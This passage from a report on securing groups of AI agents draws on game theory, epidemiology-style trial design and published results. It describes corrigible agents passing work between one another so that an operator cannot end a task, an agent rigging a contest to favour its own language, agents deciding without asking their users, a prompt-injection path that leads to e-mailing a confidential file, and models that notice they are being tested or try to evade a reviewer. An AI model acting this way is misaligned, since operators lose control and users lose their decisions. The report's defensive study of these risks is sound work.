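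Training agents to expect manipulation could have the opposite effect. If it raised their initial suspicion from 25% to 35%, the two agents would lock each other out before anything had happened. A defence that makes an attack less damaging would be safer. Suppose each agent keeps backups, so that if it holds back and is locked out, it is left with 1.5 instead of nothing. Locking the other agent out is then better only if p is above 2/3. Backups protect the agent that keeps them without harming the other agent, so they give the other agent no reason to retaliate.

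Better information is not enough if each agent cares only about its own task. Suppose locking out an agent that holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner's language is the one that gets used. Each agent then does better by locking whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 4 if the other holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the other locks. The only equilibrium is for both to lock and get 2 each, although both would get 4 by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each agent gains by breaking it.

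The three agents' instructions conflicted in this way, because the program could not end up in three languages. Many of the agents still made peace, which suggests that they also cared about something besides the task, such as what the people they worked for would want. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents could coordinate only through a shared job queue, and each kept submitting requests to avoid losing its turn. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

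### Groups that resist correction

Training an agent to resist other agents may also make it harder for people to correct. Anderson suggests that an agent under pressure to avoid exploitation may hold more firmly to its current goal. The Vending-Bench results do not test this hypothesis.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Soares and colleagues' definition of a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even if it has an incentive to resist. *Human Control* (2023) explains that such a system must at least tolerate attempts to change it or switch it off, and may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

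These conditions apply to single agents. Anderson says in a footnote that Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have shown that agents which are each corrigible can form a group that is not corrigible. The footnote does not include the result's definitions, assumptions or proof.

An invented example, separate from their proof, shows one way this can happen. In this example, an agent is corrigible if it stops working on a task whenever the operator tells it to, and a group is corrigible if the operator can end the task by giving such orders. Suppose three agents share a task. Each obeys every order to stop, but also takes over teammates' unfinished work and accepts work that they hand to it.

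The operator tells the first agent to stop, and it does. The second notices the unfinished work and continues it. When the operator stops the second agent, the third takes over, and when the operator stops the third, the first accepts the task again as a new request from a teammate. If the agents always hand over the task before the operator's next order, it never ends, even though every agent obeys.

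The example assumes that the operator gives orders to one agent at a time, that each order applies to the agent and not to the task, and that the agents hand over work faster than the operator gives orders. The operator could end the task by stopping all three agents at once or by forbidding any agent to continue it. Requiring agents to create only corrigible agents would not help, because every agent in the group is already corrigible. Handing over unfinished work is useful when an agent breaks down, and systems that isolate faulty agents rely on it, so a designer can't simply forbid it.

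A group of agents can also take a decision away from people without any agent disobeying an order to stop. In several episodes with Mythos 5, Anthropic's three agents settled their dispute with a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest program. The agent using Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the tasks their users had set. This ended the conflict peacefully, but the agents had chosen the language without asking their users.

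Agents could instead ask a person before settling such a dispute. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models games in which two agents can always ask a human for supervision. In one version, a defending agent faces an adversary, and whether it asks for help depends on its beliefs about the game and about how rational the human is. A defender that expects the human to make poor decisions may therefore prefer to deal with the adversary alone.

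## Testing a defence on a whole system

Engineers normally test a defence by giving it to randomly chosen agents and comparing them with the rest. This comparison can be badly wrong when agents affect one another, because the defence also changes conditions for the agents without it. Those agents no longer show what would have happened if no agent had the defence. A better test compares whole groups of agents, some with the defence and some without.

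### Why an ordinary trial can mislead

Random assignment makes the agents with and without a defence alike at the start, so a later difference between them should be due to the defence. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* explains that this is much harder to achieve when a treatment also affects untreated individuals, which statisticians call interference.

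Vaccine researchers have dealt with interference for over a century. In 1916 Ronald Ross described "dependent happenings", events whose frequency depends on how many individuals they have already affected. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, writes the rate of new infections as

contacts × chance of infection per contact × share of the population already infected.

The same formula can describe a malicious instruction that spreads between AI agents. Suppose a defence halves the chance that a message infects an agent, but also makes agents consult one another three times as often. At first, this causes 50% more infections than there would be without the defence. As more agents become infected, the risk grows for every agent, including those without the defence. A defence that reduces infections also benefits agents that don't have it.

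### Direct, spillover and total effects

Hudgens and Halloran separated these effects in 2008, and *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) summarises their definitions. The direct effect is the difference an agent's own defence makes to it when nothing changes about which other agents have the defence. The spillover effect, which they call indirect, is the difference other agents' defences make to an agent when its own doesn't change. The total effect combines the two. The overall effect compares a group's average outcome with what it would have been if no agent in the group had the defence.

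In an invented example, a company has 40 teams of ten agents that handle customers' requests. It picks 20 teams at random and gives a filter to five randomly chosen agents in each. Agents with the filter turn away suspicious requests, which then go to their unfiltered colleagues. Those colleagues now have more work and check it less carefully. In a month, each agent with the filter carries out 12 harmful requests and each unfiltered colleague carries out 36. In the 20 teams without filters, each agent carries out 20.

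| Effect | Comparison | Change in harmful requests per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Agents with the filter and their unfiltered colleagues | 12 − 36 = −24 |
| Spillover | Unfiltered colleagues and agents in teams without filters | 36 − 20 = +16 |
| Total | Agents with the filter and agents in teams without filters | 12 − 20 = −8 |
| Overall | Average in teams with filters and in teams without | 24 − 20 = +4 |

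The teams with filters carried out 240 harmful requests each, compared with 200 in the other teams, so the filter backfired. An engineer who looked only at the teams with filters would instead report that the filter cut harm by two-thirds. The direct effect here differs from the immediate effect used in earlier sections because both kinds of agent in a filtered team have already adjusted to the filter.

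An ordinary trial can also make a defence look worse than it is, because the defence may also help the agents that didn't receive it. In the experiments on mind viruses, warned agents sometimes cured infected colleagues. If half the agents in a team were warned and carried out an average of 8 harmful requests each, while their unwarned colleagues carried out 10 and agents in teams without warnings carried out 20, a comparison within the team would show a reduction of 2, although the average reduction across the team was 11.

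The result may depend on how many agents have the defence. If all ten agents in a team had the filter, rejected requests could not move to an unfiltered agent, and harm might fall to 10 per agent. The filter would then reduce harm when the whole team has it, even though it increases harm when only half does. Hudgens and Halloran's design can detect this. Researchers first randomly assign each group a share of members to treat, such as none, half or all, and then randomly choose which members get the treatment.

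*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* used this design in Honduras, where researchers assigned each village a share of households to treat, then picked those households at random. They expected families to influence their neighbours. To analyse the results, they assumed that nobody influenced people in other villages, and that only the share of households treated mattered, not which ones.

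Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. Teams that share a message board or a memory can affect one another, so a tester should also measure harm in neighbouring teams, as the badger researchers did in the ring around culled areas. It also matters which agents have the defence. Protecting the central agent in a star network is very different from protecting an outer one, so a tester could randomise central and outer agents separately.

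Testing whole groups is expensive because agents in the same group tend to do well or badly together. With m agents per group and a correlation of ρ between them, the comparison between groups is as precise as one with

number of agents / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent agents. If ρ is 0.5, the 400 agents in the example provide about as much information as 73 independent ones. Adding teams therefore helps more than making each team larger.

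### What a defender should specify

A test also needs a clear claim to check. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of language-model groups, lists five things a defender should state: which path the defence interrupts, what it can observe, what it can change and when, what it has to trust, and how the system recovers if prevention fails.

Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction. One agent reads the page and passes the instruction to a planner, which asks a third agent to e-mail a confidential file. Each message may look reasonable on its own. A filter between the reader and the planner blocks this path, but the instruction could still reach the planner through shared memory. The defender therefore has to specify the outcome to prevent, in this case e-mailing the file, and test the other routes that could lead to it.

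A defence's view of the system limits what it can catch. A monitor that reads only messages won't detect an instruction in shared memory, while one that covers the whole system may see only summaries. Timing also matters, because a message is easier to stop before its recipient has stored it. SAIGuard, one system in the survey, predicts how a message would change its recipient and can intercept the message before delivery.

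Some defences work only if enough agents are honest. A classical result shows that a group can reliably reach agreement when fewer than a third of its members are faulty or malicious. Two attackers among nine agents are within this limit. If each attacker creates another that also gets a vote, there are four attackers among eleven agents, which exceeds it. The defender should therefore specify who can join the group and who can create new members.

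Recovery is a separate task from stopping the spread. After the defender removes the first compromised agent, that agent's instructions may survive in other agents' memories, in files or in agents it created, and someone may still hold the passwords it gave away. Yang and colleagues say the defender should find and repair all of this damage, then verify that the system is safe again. They found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention.

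Testers also need to measure the defence's effect on harmless agents, which these five points do not cover. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) treat the distortion of messages by security monitoring as a threat in its own right. In their example, a firewall drops a detail when it rewrites a database query, so the database returns wrong or sensitive data. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting useful work separately from security. Testers should also check that the safeguards ran, since agents can finish a task without them.

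### How the arrangement of agents changes the results

Test results for one arrangement of agents may not apply to another. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful tasks to 13 arrangements of agents that used a web browser, used a desktop computer or wrote code. They kept the tasks and scoring the same across arrangements and recorded whether agents refused during planning, refused later, took some harmful steps or completed the task.

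Some arrangements divided the tools among specialists, so one agent could only click and another could only fill in forms. In the star layouts, the central agent instructed the others. In a mesh, every agent is connected to every other agent. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed.

| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
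|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Star, one worker | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| Star, two specialists | 38% | 26% | 5% |
| Star, four specialists | 31% | 18% | 9% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16% | 43% | 16% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7% | 21% | 14% |

In the browser tests, dividing the tools among four specialists in a star tripled the share of harmful tasks that the agents completed, even though giving each agent only a few tools limits the damage it can do alone. Refusals during planning fell from 75% to 45%. Hagag and colleagues suggest that specialists saw only small, harmless-looking steps, while agents in a mesh saw the whole request and could recognise its purpose.

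With four specialists, the star was the most dangerous layout for browser tasks but the safest for code and desktop tasks. The chain was worst for code, perhaps because a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification by the time the designer passed it to the programmer. The desktop results are less reliable, since the difference between 5% and 16% is only five tasks. A recheck near the end also found discrepancies in 7% of the results it covered, so small differences in the table mean little.

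Tests of ordinary performance did not show the danger. The single agent completed 93% of harmless browser tasks, and specialists arranged in a star completed 95% to 98%. The rate of harmful completions also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks however the researchers divided the roles, while Qwen3-VL completed 9% as a single agent and 40% with two specialists.

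Hagag and colleagues did not test any dedicated defences, so their results do not show which arrangement of agents would benefit most from a filter or monitor. But a defence that isolates an agent or reassigns its work also changes the arrangement, and the remaining agents may then refuse fewer harmful requests. Testers should therefore repeat their safety tests on the system after the defence has acted.

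### Few published tests cover groups

Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of agent groups. Only 16 test a defence, and 42 keep the same agents in the group throughout. For 21 of the works, a single agent could have faced the same attack, but only six compared the group with a single agent. Without that comparison, a tester can't tell whether interaction between the agents made the attack worse.

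The works also use "attack success rate" to mean different things. Suppose each malicious message has a 10% chance of succeeding and an attacker sends ten in a run. The success rate per message is 10%, but if the attempts are independent, the rate per run is 65%. A reader who compared one system's rate per message with another's rate per run could misjudge which system was safer.

Developers publish their own results in system cards. The card for Claude Opus 5 lists multi-agent orchestration among the capabilities Anthropic tested. Anthropic also measured how the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 responded to harmful requests in single messages and longer conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra also covers harmful requests, including ones the model received while working as an agent. In September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents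 that run on the model.

Tests of how one model answers requests cannot show how a safeguard on one agent changes the behaviour of others. Developers can test this by comparing swarms of agents with and without the defence. Anthropic ran a similar experiment to study coordination, in which several swarms each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and it varied the model, the number of agents and the prompt.

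### What simulations can reveal

In a simulation, researchers can run the same system three ways: without the defence, with the defence while the other agents repeat their recorded actions, and with the defence while all agents can react. The difference between the first two runs is the immediate effect, and the difference between the last two is the response effect. If the agents are language models, their recorded replies may stop making sense once one agent's messages change, so the second run works best over short periods.

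Researchers can also test a defence by causing faults on purpose. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe proposals to delay or corrupt messages and see whether the group copes. Before using automatic isolation, an operator could isolate a healthy agent in a copy of the system and check whether the other agents become overloaded or abandon safeguards.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Algithami, 2025) tests a defence in 87,480 runs of two simple games, in which agents share a resource or contribute to a common fund. The large number of runs doesn't make the simulations realistic. The defence detects rule-breaking, estimates which agents are responsible, and penalises them or changes how they act. It reduced rule-breaking in 96% of the 324 settings, but the median reduction was 12%. In one setting with 50 agents, the share of actions that broke the rule fell from 75% to 63%, but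 the agents also divided the resource less equally.

In that version of the resource game, penalties alone achieved almost nothing, and nearly all of the improvement came from changing how the agents acted. When Algithami added attackers to runs of 2,000 steps, the defence took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation. Agents in these games choose only how much to request or contribute, so they cannot lie to another agent or persuade it to join them.

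Simulations can include slow responses if researchers know what to model. *Spillover benefit of pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV prevention* simulates a trial that randomly assigns groups and then individuals, and measures outcomes two years later. For a real system of AI agents, researchers may not know which slow responses to include.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Realistic tasks may reduce this problem. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried 5% of the time. The simulation tested how the models responded to a defence, but Astra might still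 act differently outside it.

### Releasing a defence in stages

An operator can first run a defence on a live system without letting it block anything, much as engineers did before they retuned the thresholds for route damping. This reveals false positives at little risk, but the operator has to switch the defence on somewhere to measure how agents react to it.

The Ebola vaccine trial in West Africa offers a model for doing this fairly. As Halloran explains, researchers grouped each new patient's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts, into a "ring". They chose at random whether to vaccinate the eligible adults in a ring immediately or 21 days later. From the tenth day after the random choice, nobody vaccinated in the immediate rings became ill, compared with 16 people in the delayed rings. An operator could give a defence to randomly chosen groups of agents now and to the rest three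 weeks later. The delay leaves some groups exposed for longer, but every group gets the defence.

A small first stage may not show how attackers will respond to the defence. If only 5% of groups have it, attackers lose little by carrying on as before. Once every group has it, they have much more reason to look for a way around it. The operator should therefore increase the share of groups with the defence gradually and measure at each stage.

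Once every group has the defence, there are no undefended groups left for comparison. Halloran describes a method for estimating whether protection has faded. Suppose a defence prevented 80% of incidents in the first stage. In the second stage, the newly defended groups have 10 incidents, so researchers infer that they would have had 50 without the defence. An equal number of groups that got the defence earlier have 25 incidents in the same period, so their protection has fallen to 50%.

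This method assumes that a defence works as well for latecomers as it did for the first groups, which may be false if attackers have learned to evade it. Both sets of groups might then have 25 incidents. Assuming that the defence still prevented 80% of incidents, the researchers would infer that the latecomers would have had 125 without it. If it prevented only 50%, the correct figure would be 50. Leaving a few randomly chosen groups undefended would reveal the mistake, but those groups would remain exposed to attack.

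### Reversible restrictions and gradual readmission

If a defence is easy to switch off, an operator can turn it on and off at random times and compare the same system in both states. This needs fewer systems than a trial of whole groups and reveals quick reactions. But if agents take three days to return to their earlier behaviour and the operator switches every day, the two states will look much the same even if the defence has a large effect. Switching less often reduces this problem but leaves the system unprotected for longer at a time.

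Reversible restrictions also limit the damage from false positives. An operator can suspend an agent's permissions but keep its memory, so it can return to work if the suspicion proves wrong. Restrictions can expire automatically, as Algithami's penalties do after a fixed number of steps. Longer penalties reduce the communication needed per step but make the defence slower to react. Lifting a restriction does not undo everything that happened in the meantime. Other agents may have taken over the suspended agent's work, or stopped using a safeguard it provided.

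Gradual readmission can test whether a suspended agent is safe. The agent might first read messages without replying, then do low-risk tasks that another agent checks, and only later regain its full permissions. This slows work and requires extra checking. Suppose a compromised agent has an independent 5% chance of misbehaving in each task, and the checker notices every violation. The agent would still have a 36% chance of completing 20 trial tasks without being caught. Reducing that chance below 5% would take 59 tasks.

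An attacker that waits until it regains full permissions will pass any number of trial tasks. Operators should therefore keep monitoring agents after readmission, and let them back a few at a time. If 20 agents return together and the attacks resume, it will be hard to tell which one is responsible. Returning agents in random order would also let operators compare groups whose agents have returned with groups still waiting, to measure how much useful work the isolation prevented.
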